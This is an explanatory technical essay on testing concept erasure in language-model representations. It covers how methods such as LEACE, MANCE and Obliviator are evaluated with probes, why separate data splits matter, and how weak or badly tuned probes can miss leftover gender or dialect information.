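# Measuring how much concept information survives an erasure intervention

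## What an erasure test tries to find out

Concept erasure edits a model's internal representations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, which carry facts that the task may not need, such as the gender of the person a biography describes, the dialect of a tweet, or whether a comment is toxic. A company that sorts job applications may want to remove gender from the vectors before they reach a classifier, while a researcher may want to remove it to observe how the model behaves without it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasoning behind both uses: a model's output cannot hold more information about an attribute than the hidden states that produce it, so erasing the attribute from those states also removes it from everything the model computes from them.

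Checking whether an erasure worked is the hard part, because few erasers come with a proof that covers every possible way of reading the vectors. The usual check is to train a classifier to predict gender from the edited vectors. If it really does well, the vectors still contain information about gender. A low score could mean either that the information is gone or that the classifier failed to find it.

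### The setting

The representation X is a vector of numbers that a model produces for each text. BERT, a 2018 language model that erasure papers still use heavily, produces 768 numbers, and larger models produce several thousand. The concept Z is the label to remove. The eraser is a function r, fitted on examples with known labels, that turns X into an edited vector X′ = r(X). A probe is a classifier that predicts Z from X′.

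The running example is gender in short biographies. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each belongs to one of 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns, which gives a label with two values, and they acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse who graduated with honours and has years of experience in patient support. A classifier has to guess "nurse" from everything after the opening sentence. Deleting "she" and "Nancy" is a crude way to hide her gender, because other words can still indicate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to a blind orchestra audition, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes behind the curtain.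 Concept erasure works on the biography's vector instead of its text, and it has to remove these indirect clues as well.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) counts 53.7% of the biographies as male and 46.3% as female, so a probe that ignores the vector and always answers "male" is right 53.7% of the time. This accuracy, called the majority baseline, is the chance level here, rather than 50%. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measures leakage, the concept information that remains, by subtracting the majority baseline from the accuracy of a newly trained probe.

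The probe must be trained from scratch on the edited vectors, because an old classifier can fail even when the information survives. If an eraser only flips the sign of every number, a gender classifier trained before the edit will fail, but a new one will easily recover the information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) first trained a model to hide an attribute, then trained an "attacker network" on the finished model's representations, without access to the encoder or the original text. They say an attribute has leaked if a classifier can predict it better than chance, and is guarded if nobody can train such a classifier. An experiment can show that an attribute has leaked, but it can't prove that one is guarded, because that would require ruling out every possible classifier.

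Erasing a concept is easy if nothing else has to be preserved, because replacing every vector with zeros leaves nothing for a probe to find. Papers therefore also report how accurately the edited vectors still predict something worth keeping, which for the biographies is profession. An eraser that has to keep 28 professions distinguishable must leave a great deal of structure in the vectors, and leftover information about gender can remain undetected in that structure.

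### The erasers and the tweets

Elazar and Goldberg examined adversarial training, which trains two networks together. An adversary learns to predict the concept from the representation, while the encoder that produces the representation learns to perform its main task and to make the adversary fail.

Most of the other erasers edit vectors that the language model has already produced, without changing the model itself. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the vectors onto the directions that this classifier ignores, and repeats, because a new linear classifier can often recover part of the concept from other directions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a single formula instead of repeated rounds. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor can beat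 a constant guess if and only if every value of the concept has the same average vector. LEACE is the affine edit that makes these averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. This ensures linear guardedness, which means that the vectors contain no usable information about the concept for linear predictors.

Several methods try to defend against nonlinear probes. KCE and kSAL use kernels to map the vectors into a much larger feature space and perform a linear erasure there. KRaM also uses kernels, with an objective from rate-distortion theory. Akbari and colleagues object that linear erasure in a kernel space protects only against linear adversaries in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when the variables are independent.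 It then realigns the output so that the useful information is easier to keep, and repeats both steps.

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) trains a nonlinear probe, uses the probe's gradient to find a small change that would weaken its prediction, and keeps only the part of that change that stays close to vectors the model produces for natural inputs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a conditional autoencoder instead. An encoder compresses X into a code, a decoder rebuilds X from the code and the concept label, and an HSIC penalty pushes the code towards independence from the concept. The code doesn't have to contain the label because the decoder receives it separately.

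Besides the biographies, these tests often use two sets of tweets, both derived from a corpus of 59.2 million. In DIAL-Sentiment, the task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and in DIAL-Mention, it is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user. Elazar and Goldberg took the sentiment labels from emojis and the mention labels from @-tags, then deleted the emojis and tags from the text. The concept to erase is called race, but its labels are dialects, African-American or Standard American English, which an automatic method guessed from the tweet's words and the author's location. In the versions that Simai and colleagues use, Standard American English makes up 63.07% of DIAL-Sentiment and exactly half of DIAL-Mention. A probe that predicts dialect with 60% accuracy is therefore below the majority baseline on DIAL-Sentiment but ten points above it on DIAL-Mention.

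### What a probe's score can establish

Information theory makes the burglar's problem exact. Entropy measures how uncertain the concept is before anyone looks at a vector. With p(z) for the share of each concept value,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

For 53.7% male and 46.3% female this comes to 0.996 bits, a hair under the one bit of a fair coin. Now let someone see the edited vector x′. What they could know at best is the true posterior p(z | x′), the actual probability of each gender among people whose biographies give that vector. The entropy of this posterior, averaged over all vectors, is the conditional entropy H(Z | X′). Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

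I(X′; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X′).

The mutual information between the vector and the concept is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it is defined without any limit on what an observer can compute. By the data-processing inequality, an eraser that computes X′ from X alone can lower the mutual information or leave it unchanged but never raise it. Belrose and colleagues use the same inequality to reason from hidden states to outputs.

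Nobody knows the true posterior. A probe supplies an approximation, q(z | x′), and pays −log₂ q(z | x′) bits on each example: almost nothing when it gave the right answer a high probability, a great deal when it was confidently wrong. The average payment over the whole population is the probe's expected cross-entropy, CE(q). To see how it relates to mutual information, split the payment on a single example in two:

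−log₂ q(z | x′) = −log₂ p(z | x′) + log₂ [ p(z | x′) / q(z | x′) ].

Then average both sides over all examples. The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy. The other becomes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the probe's prediction, a measure of how far apart two distributions are; call it D(q). So CE(q) = H(Z | X′) + D(q), and subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives

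H(Z) − CE(q) = I(X′; Z) − D(q).

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) write out this identity in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, following Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A tester can estimate the left side, which is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's loss. The right side is the mutual information, which the tester wants to know, minus an error of unknown size. This error is a divergence, which is never negative, so the left side is a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is exact only if the probe matches the true posterior.

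An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the edited vector has two coordinates, a and b. A coin toss sets a to +1 or −1, and b equals a for men and −a for women. The average vector is (0, 0) for both genders, so by the theorem behind LEACE no linear probe can beat a constant guess. The best linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.996 bits and so establishes zero leakage, just as it would if the vector were pure noise. But the product of a and b is always +1 for men and −1 for women, so the mutual information is the full 0.996 bits, and D(q) for the linear probe is also 0.996 bits. A more flexible probe that has partly learned this rule and always assigns 80% probability to the correct gender has a cross-entropy of 0.322 bits, which establishes at least 0.674 bits of leakage.

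The bound can be negative. For example, a probe that assigns 90% probability to one gender and is right half the time has a cross-entropy loss of about 1.74 bits per example, which is more than the labels' entropy. A negative bound like this is evidence only about the probe, not the eraser.

Zhu and Rudzicz warn, based on the identity, that a low cross-entropy may come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well, and that the loss alone cannot distinguish the two. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction because a better probe only tightens the bound, and they advise using the best probe available. For detecting leakage, their advice looks right. If the vector and the concept are independent, then I(X′; Z) is zero and no probe has an expected cross-entropy below H(Z). A better probe can bring the expected score closer to the true value but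 not past it. However, this bound applies to the average over the whole population. A tester has a finite sample, on which a score can exceed the true value by luck, or through memorisation if the probe was trained on the same examples.

Most erasure papers report accuracy instead of bits, but the same asymmetry holds. If the representations are independent of gender, no classifier can expect to beat the majority baseline of 53.7%. Accuracy above that by more than chance therefore shows that they still contain information about gender, while accuracy of 53.7% shows very little by itself.

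### Missed leakage and false leakage

An erasure test can fail to detect concept information that remains (missed leakage) or indicate that information remains when none does (false leakage). Missed leakage is the greater danger for someone who relies on the eraser to keep gender out of hiring decisions. The harm from false leakage is less obvious. It can lead people to reject a good eraser, or lead the designer to keep erasing until information about professions is lost too.

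Either error can enter at any part of the test.

| Part of the test | How it can miss leakage | How it can report false leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The tester scores the probe on biographies that the eraser learned from, where the edit may work better than on new ones | Copies of one biography sit in both the training and the test data, so the probe recognises the person and recalls the label |
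| Probe | The probe is too simple for the pattern, or its training stalls | A large probe memorises its training examples, and the tester scores it on those |
| Score | Accuracy stays at the majority baseline although the probabilities move | The tester compares with 50% where the baseline is 53.7%, or reports the luckiest of many runs |
| Statistical test | The sample is too small to show a weak dependence | Chance alone produces a gap in this sample |
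| Adversary | The real adversary has more labels, a stronger model or knowledge of the eraser | The test grants help that the adversary in question will never have |

Even a perfect probe can score no better than the majority baseline when the edited vectors still carry information about gender. Suppose the probability of "male" given the edited vector ranges from 51% to 90% across biographies, with an average of 53.7%. "Male" is then the best guess for every biography, so the probe's accuracy is exactly the 53.7% baseline.

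Both errors also depend on what the eraser was supposed to achieve. LEACE is meant to protect against linear predictors. If a neural network recovers gender after LEACE, the leakage is real as measured by mutual information, but LEACE has not failed at its aim. Simai and colleagues aim for full independence, so the same finding would be a failure for their eraser. Avitan and colleagues describe their own numbers as measurements under a fixed probe protocol, with no guarantee that the concept cannot be recovered.

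In the biographies, profession also predicts gender. If an eraser removes every trace of gender except what follows from the person being a nurse, a probe that has learned that most nurses are women will still beat the majority baseline. That result is correct, because the mutual information between the representation and gender is above zero. Whether to call this leakage depends on whether the aim was to make gender unpredictable or to remove the model's own record of it, and the probe's score is the same for both aims.

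## Separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing

An eraser learns from a sample of labelled vectors, so it can overfit that sample just as a probe can. It removes the differences it finds between the men's and women's biographies in the sample. Some of these differences hold for biographies in general, and others are due to chance. New biographies have different chance differences, and they still contain part of the general difference after erasure.

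LEACE is the easiest case to analyse because its guarantee is exact. For a concept with two values, making the class means equal requires deleting only one direction, the difference between the two means. The guarantee in *LEACE* concerns the means of the whole population, which are unknown, so in practice LEACE computes the means of its fitting sample and deletes the difference between those. The covariance between vectors and labels is zero exactly when the class means are equal, so after erasure it is zero in the fitting sample but only close to zero elsewhere.

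### How much LEACE leaves behind

We can calculate the size of the remainder if we assume that the two classes are equally common, that the eraser sees n independent examples with n/2 in each class, and that the vectors in each class are Gaussian with the same known covariance. Rescaling the vectors so that this covariance becomes the identity matrix doesn't change the accuracy a linear probe can reach. Let δ be the true difference between the class means after rescaling. Its length |δ| is the standardized mean difference. The best probe has accuracy Φ(|δ|/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This accuracy is 50% when |δ| is 0 and 99% when |δ| is 4.65.

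Each sample mean averages n/2 vectors, so each of its coordinates has a sampling variance of 2/n, and the difference between two such means has a variance of 4/n. LEACE therefore works with

δ̂ = δ + ε,

where the error ε has d coordinates with variance 4/n each, and so an expected squared length of 4d/n. Call the edit P. It deletes the direction δ̂, which means that Pδ̂ = 0 and

Pδ = P(δ̂ − ε) = −Pε.

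The part of the true difference that survives is the sampling error, less whatever part of the error lies along δ̂. If the concept is strong, meaning that |δ|² is much larger than 4d/n, then δ̂ points mostly along δ, and deleting it takes away only about one of the error's d coordinates. So

|Pδ|² ≈ 4(d − 1)/n ≈ 4d/n.

A linear probe with unlimited fresh data then reaches an accuracy of Φ(√(d/n)). For BERT's 768 dimensions and 7,200 fitting examples, that is Φ(0.327), or about 63%. With 100,000 fitting examples, accuracy falls to about 53.5%, and reducing it to 51% takes about 1.2 million. The formula does not depend on the strength of the concept, but for a weak concept the remaining difference is smaller, since it cannot exceed the original difference.

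This result depends more on independence and class balance than on the other assumptions. Ten copies of one biography count as one example because they aren't independent. If a share p of the examples has the concept, 4/n becomes 1/(np(1 − p)), which is about five times as large when p is 5%. The result doesn't require LEACE to use the true covariance. The covariance estimate affects how LEACE moves the vectors, but a linear probe on the edited vectors can still use any weighting of the original coordinates that gives δ̂ a score of zero. The Gaussian assumption is needed only to convert a distance into an accuracy.

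The calculation covers only class means. At d = 768, an eraser that also equalises the covariances of the two classes has to estimate 295,296 separate numbers per class instead of 768. Avitan and colleagues stop at this second-order structure in the closed-form stage of their method, and remove only two directions of it, because they judge about 7,000 examples too few to estimate anything of higher order.

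Assuming unlimited fresh data also overstates how accurate a probe will be in practice. After erasure with an eraser fitted on 7,200 examples, a simple probe that assigns each vector to the nearer class mean reaches about 59% accuracy when it learns those means from 7,200 fresh examples, and about 56% when it learns them from 2,400. A tester who uses nearly all the data to fit the eraser will therefore detect little of the concept information that remains.

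### Results on data the eraser has not seen

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses three disjoint samples: one to fit the eraser, one to train a linear probe and one to score the probe. It points out that earlier work, including the LEACE paper, often trained the probe on the same data as the eraser. LEACE has zero linear leakage on that data by construction, so the test was almost certain to show none.

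They tested two versions of BERT on the biographies, the released model and one fine-tuned to predict profession. They also tested HuBERT, a speech model, on recordings of people reading aloud. They erased either the phone (the speech sound) or the speaker's identity from HuBERT.

| Erased concept and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
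| Gender, fine-tuned BERT | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Profession, BERT | 74.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Profession, fine-tuned BERT | 84.1% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Phones, HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Speakers, HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

The eraser removes profession completely from the original BERT vectors but leaves five points of gender leakage, more than the formula would suggest. With balanced classes, an eraser fitted on half of the 397,340 biographies should leave a linear probe at about 52.5%, so error in the means probably explains only part of the leakage. It doesn't explain the fifteen points after fine-tuning. One possible cause is that the eraser and the fine-tuning used the same biographies. A network can produce different vectors for texts it was trained on than for new texts, and an eraser fitted on vectors from the training texts may not work as well on the others. This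 is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

In the speech experiment, Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser, LEACE, on five hours of recordings by 40 speakers. They trained the probe on 240 minutes by 40 other speakers and tested it on another 100 minutes by those same people. The probe identified the speaker correctly 54.4% of the time. When they changed only the eraser's fitting data, using the probe's training data instead, accuracy fell to 2.7%, exactly the baseline.

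Sampling error does not fully explain the leakage here either, because the eraser learned the directions that separate one group of speakers and was then tested on a different group. Fitting it on 1,172 speakers while still removing 40 dimensions reduced the leakage only to 39.7%. Removing 700 of the 768 dimensions reduced it to 3.7%, but roughly tripled the phone recognition error rate, from 12.4% to 36.6%. More examples of the same speakers would not have been enough, because speaker identity is a concept that takes new values in new data.

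The same effect can occur without a change of population. Researchers removed concept directions from a language model and trained linear classifiers on two samples from one distribution. A classifier stayed at chance when it trained on the data used for the removal, but did better when it trained on a disjoint set.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

Most guarantees for erasers assume a known distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs an eraser that removes a concept perfectly when the vectors take finitely many values and their distribution is known, but notes that the distribution may be hard to estimate from few samples.

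*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample-size guarantee for a fairness method that compresses vectors while deleting the mean difference between two groups and, optionally, some directions in which their second moments differ. With enough examples, the overlap between the directions the method keeps and those it should have deleted is, with high probability, at most a tolerance ε. The part of the required sample size that concerns the mean difference grows as 1/ε², and also grows as the mean difference shrinks or the smaller group gets rarer.

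This agrees with the calculation above, where the surviving fraction of δ is √(4d/n)/|δ|. Setting that fraction equal to ε gives n = 4d/(ε²|δ|²). The bound of Lee and colleagues omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how quickly more data helps but doesn't give a figure for a particular eraser and dataset.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, do get a figure, by restricting the encoder. Theirs is a decision tree that sorts every record into one of k leaves and gives all the records in a leaf the same representation. An adversary then sees only which leaf a record is in, and its best strategy is to guess the group that is over-represented there. A tester can count how often that would succeed. The procedure goes in steps:

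1. Fit the tree on training data, and use the same data to bound the overall share of each group.
2. On validation data, which the tree has never used, compute an upper limit for each group's share in each leaf. The permitted error is divided among the k leaves so that all the limits hold together.
3. On test data, average these limits over the records and add a margin for sampling error in the average.

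The second step needs new data because training selected the tree's leaves partly for looking balanced on the training records. The result is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within the two groups) of every possible probe. In one example using health records, with age as the protected attribute, the bound is 69.6%. That is far above the 50% expected from chance, but it also covers probes that nobody has tried. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 classifiers on those representations, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed within the corresponding limit on unfairness.

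The method does not work on ordinary language-model vectors. Two biographies almost never produce the same 768 numbers, so there are almost no repeated vectors to count. For LEACE and the nonlinear erasers, a test on new data is still the main evidence.

### Scores below chance

Fitting the eraser on all the data before splitting it causes a stranger error. Suppose a tester applies LEACE to 7,200 vectors, trains a probe on half of them and scores it on the other half. In the 7,200 edited vectors together, the two class means are identical. If the halves A and B have the same size and the same class balance, their mean differences have to cancel:

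D_A + D_B = 0, so D_B = −D_A.

Neither is zero, because each half has its own sampling error. The probe learns the direction D_A from the first half, but in the second half the order of men and women along that direction is reversed.

Under the assumptions used earlier, the squared length of D_A is again about 4d/n. A probe that picks the nearer class mean then has an accuracy of Φ(−√(d/n)), or 37%, which is as far below 50% as the earlier 63% was above it. A smaller test set lowers the accuracy further, because the difference in a few vectors has to offset the difference in all the others. If the tester trains on nine tenths of the data and scores on one tenth, the same calculation gives 16%.

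Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, met this problem when they tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people without relying on brain size, which is larger on average in men. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation, performance fell significantly below chance in all their white-matter analyses and some of their grey-matter ones. They think this happened because even random features correlate slightly with the labels in a finite sample, and the regression made these correlations smaller than they would be by chance. When they refitted the regression on the training part of each fold, the bias disappeared.

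That remedy is not enough for testing an eraser. Snoek and colleagues removed brain size and then predicted gender, whereas in an erasure test the probe predicts the same concept that the eraser removed. If the eraser and the probe share the training part of each fold, the score will no longer fall below chance, but a linear probe trained after LEACE will still have no linear information about the concept to learn from.

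The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for one setting, with 768 dimensions, balanced classes and LEACE fitted on 7,200 vectors.

| The probe learns from | The tester scores it on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The eraser's 7,200 vectors | New vectors | 50% |
| Half of the eraser's vectors | The other half | 37% |
| 7,200 new vectors | Other new vectors | 59% |
| Unlimited new vectors | Other new vectors | 63% |

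The amount of gender information left in the population is essentially the same in every row. The probe that scores 37% is right about half the time on new biographies, so its score is not a sign that the eraser went too far, and flipping its answers would not help an adversary.

### Which data goes where

A sound test needs four samples with no overlap.

1. **Eraser sample.** The tester fits everything here that the eraser takes from data: means, covariances, scaling, kernel settings and any probes that the eraser trains for its own use. After that the eraser is frozen.
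2. **Probe-training sample.** The tester applies the frozen eraser to new vectors and trains fresh probes on the result.
3. **Tuning sample.** Scores on this sample decide the probe's size, its regularisation and when its training stops. They also decide the eraser's settings, including the number of rounds.
4. **Test sample.** The tester uses it once, when nothing is left to choose.

The data should be split by whatever could repeat across examples. All the biographies of one person belong in the same sample, and so do all the recordings of one speaker if the eraser has to work on speakers who weren't in its fitting data. Any texts used to fine-tune the language model should stay out of all four samples, unless the eraser will only process those texts.

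With little data, a tester can rotate the samples through fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing, refit the eraser each time, and average the scores. The average describes the erasure method at that sample size, not any particular eraser. To test a finished eraser that a company is about to use, the tester has to keep the eraser sample fixed.

Fitting the eraser on a quarter, a half and all of its sample also helps test whether overfitting causes the leakage. If it does, each doubling of the sample size should halve the remaining squared mean difference. Leakage that does not shrink as the sample grows has some other source, such as nonlinear structure or a difference between the samples.

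### Choosing when to stop erasing

Many erasers work in rounds, so researchers must choose which round to keep. MANCE runs for 60 rounds. For each text setting, Avitan and colleagues split 12,000 examples into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. They fitted the eraser on the training split and scored every round on the test split. They reported the round whose probe accuracy was closest to the majority baseline, considering only rounds that kept the damage to a control task, such as predicting profession, within a fixed limit. They used the validation split only to stop the probes' training early.

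So the same test score is used to choose the round and to report its leakage. With 2,400 test examples and roughly balanced classes, the standard error of an accuracy is about one percentage point. Avitan and colleagues count a result as "at chance" if it is within half a point of the baseline. If the true leakage were two points in each of 20 eligible rounds, a single round picked in advance would land within that half point about 6% of the time. If the errors in the 20 rounds were independent, at least one round would do so 71% of the time. The real figure is lower because the rounds share test examples and so have similar errors, but choosing a round this way always biases the reported leakage downwards. The same split also determines which rounds stay within the damage limit, so a round can meet that limit by luck too. In the image experiments, the test split has 300 pictures, so each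 picture changes the accuracy by a third of a point.

Studies of ordinary classifiers suggest how large such effects can be. *EasyClassifier* (2026) reports a test of a classification tool on random labels, where an unbiased accuracy estimate should be about 50%. Picking the best of several classifiers and reporting its cross-validation score gave 55.6%, while a nested procedure that separated selection from evaluation gave 48.8%. In the simulations of *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), this kind of bias tended to be larger when there was no signal to find, as is the case after a good erasure. Both works study selection of the highest accuracy, which also occurs when a tester reports the best of several probes, whereas choosing an erasure round favours the lowest accuracy.

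The selection also favors MANCE, which gets up to 60 attempts at a lucky score, while LEACE gets one. This cannot explain the main result, which is that with a damage limit of three points, LEACE leaves 18.6 points of leakage on average and the full version of MANCE leaves 0.0. It could affect the comparison between the full version and a simpler one, which leaves 1.0, and the count of 32 settings out of 37 "at chance". Averaging over many settings reduces random error but not a bias they all share.

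It may matter more that the probes learn from the same 7,200 training vectors used to fit the eraser, since the validation split is reserved for early stopping. The language models in the study have up to 5,376 dimensions. According to the formula for LEACE alone, a linear probe trained on unlimited fresh data would reach about 80% accuracy at that size. The later rounds of MANCE may well remove much of the remaining information, but probes trained on the eraser's own data are poorly suited to testing whether they do.

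Both problems are easy to fix, since Avitan and colleagues already have a validation split and used only 12,000 of the nearly 400,000 biographies. They could train the probes on biographies that the eraser never used, choose the round on the validation split and score that round once on the test split. Before the test, it would help to train new probes from different random starting points. A round can show low leakage simply because its probe trained badly, and choosing the round with the lowest leakage tends to favor such rounds.

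## Probes too weak to find what remains

Clean data splits do not help if the probe cannot learn the pattern the eraser left behind, and a probe can miss such a pattern completely. Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common classes and the representation is a single number, x. In both classes x is normally distributed with mean 0, but its variance is 1 in the narrow class and 4 in the wide class.

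Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns nothing here. Its cross-entropy is lowest when the slope is zero, so it gives each class a probability of 50% whatever x is. The theorem behind LEACE predicts this for any two classes with equal means. Yet a value far from 0, in either direction, probably comes from the wide class. The two densities are equal when

x²/2 = x²/8 + ln 2,

which gives x² ≈ 1.85. The best rule therefore answers "wide" whenever |x| is above 1.36. It is right for 83% of the narrow class and 50% of the wide class, or 66% overall. Logistic regression can learn this rule too if it receives x² as an extra input.

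If the vector has d independent coordinates of this kind, the best rule compares its squared length with 1.85d, and accuracy rises quickly with d.

| Coordinates | Logistic regression | Best quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% |

The theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, but not accuracy. Predicting "wide" whenever x is above 1.36, a single cutoff chosen purely for accuracy, would be right 58% of the time. Using more coordinates would not improve on that, because every linear combination of them has the same two distributions up to scale.

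A probe from a suitable family can still fail because it has too little capacity. For example, the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, with ten input coordinates and two hidden units depends on only two input directions. All pairs of directions are equally informative here, so the network cannot beat the 74% achievable in two dimensions, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

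A probe with more capacity needs more training data. A quadratic probe with a separate weight for every square and pairwise product of the 768 numbers in a BERT representation has 295,296 weights. Trained on 7,200 examples, it will mostly fit noise unless it is strongly regularised. A probe that uses only the representation's squared length has just one weight.

Bad settings can also ruin a good probe. A support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel classifies a new vector by its similarity to training vectors, measured as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). A large γ makes the similarity fade quickly with distance. If each of 768 coordinates has variance 1, the squared distance between two vectors is typically about 1,536. With γ = 10, their similarity is e^(−15,360), which a computer rounds to zero, so the SVM gives every new vector the same answer. With γ near 1/1,536, it works normally.

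### An adversary that trains with the encoder

In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg showed that a probe with the right architecture and enough data can still give misleading results because it was trained alongside the model it was supposed to test. Their encoder, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), turned a tweet into a vector. One MLP predicted the tweet's sentiment from this vector, and another, the adversary, predicted its dialect. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passed the vector forward unchanged but flipped the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a single update trained the adversary to predict dialect and the encoder to make that prediction harder.

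The training set had 166,000 tweets and the development set 10,000, both balanced so that chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like complete erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. With the same architecture and the same tweets, it reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

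They repeated the comparison for other attributes, using tweets from 436 users for whom annotators had recorded age and gender. The accuracies in the table come from newly trained classifiers.

| Task and attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training | Lead over the training adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
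| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

The lead in the first row is 5.0 points rather than 7.0, apparently because an accuracy of 49% was counted as 51%. The two are equally informative, since reversing the predictions of a binary classifier with 49% accuracy gives 51%.

Both classifiers had the same architecture, so capacity cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during adversarial training. It only has to fool the adversary's current weights, and by the time the adversary has adapted, the encoder represents the information differently. A new classifier trained afterward learns from fixed vectors.

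Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had removed the information from its training tweets but failed to do so for new ones. They trained classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, and accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. So the information survived in the training tweets too, although a 2019 re-examination questioned how well such classifiers generalise to new samples.

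Making the adversary stronger helped only somewhat. The changes tested were a larger hidden layer (up to 8,000 units instead of 300), more weight in the loss, and several adversaries at once, and none of them removed the leakage in every setting. For sentiment and dialect, no larger adversary did better than the original one. Five adversaries together reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task.

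### Erasing a concept for one kernel only

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether some kernel's feature space captures all of the gender information, so that erasing gender there would defeat every nonlinear classifier. They used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and labelled words as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with any of their kernels predicted the label with over 99% accuracy.

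Their method, KCE, erased one direction in each kernel's feature space. They then trained a network to make the corresponding edit to the original word vectors, and tried to recover gender from the edited vectors. The table gives accuracies averaged over several settings of the erasing kernel.

| Kernel used for erasure | SVM with the same kernel and settings | SVM with the same type of kernel, settings chosen separately | MLP with one hidden layer |
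|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |

After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered almost all of the concept information, though a tester using the same kernel would have judged the erasure fairly successful. An ordinary MLP also recovered almost all of the information, whichever kernel was used for the erasure.

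Making two classes match on one set of features does not make them match on others. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one class. In the other class, it is 0 half the time and +√2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so a quadratic probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But checking whether |x| equals 1 gives the correct label every time.

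The sigmoid-kernel adversary predicted gender almost perfectly from the original vectors, but it scored 49% after every erasure, even where a linear SVM reached 65%. Good performance before erasure therefore does not show that a probe works on the edited vectors, where the scale and shape of the data may be quite different.

Linear probes matter as well as nonlinear ones. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, erase a concept by projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions in which the distributions of the classes match, as measured with Gaussian kernels. A perfect match would include equal means, but they found that the optimisation can leave strong linear signals behind. When they ran LEACE first, accuracy in predicting binary gender from GloVe vectors fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, even though that version kept 125 dimensions instead of 75. A linear probe takes very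 little compute to train and would catch this kind of failure. Their reported accuracies come only from MLPs and are averages over five runs rather than the strongest result.

### Information that MLPs failed to learn

Akbari and colleagues found a more troubling case while testing variants of their own method, Obliviator. They trained an encoder with four hidden layers once, using the same HSIC-based loss, instead of repeating the method's usual rounds of training and realignment. MLP probes on the resulting vectors scored at chance, but an RBF-kernel SVM with γ = 10 reached about 80%.

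Akbari and colleagues then used the realignment step to reduce the dimension of these vectors and trained the MLPs again. This time the MLPs did about as well as the SVM. The reduced vectors are a function of the erased ones, so the reduction cannot have restored information about gender. They conclude that the MLPs had failed because of training difficulties and that the sensitive information had been there throughout. If they had used only MLPs on the full vectors, they would have reported complete erasure, even though an SVM could predict gender from those vectors four times out of five.

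They explain that an encoder is a deterministic function, so it can mix the men's and women's vectors in a way that someone could still reverse. Erasure requires the two distributions to overlap so that the probability that any given vector came from a man equals men's share of the data.

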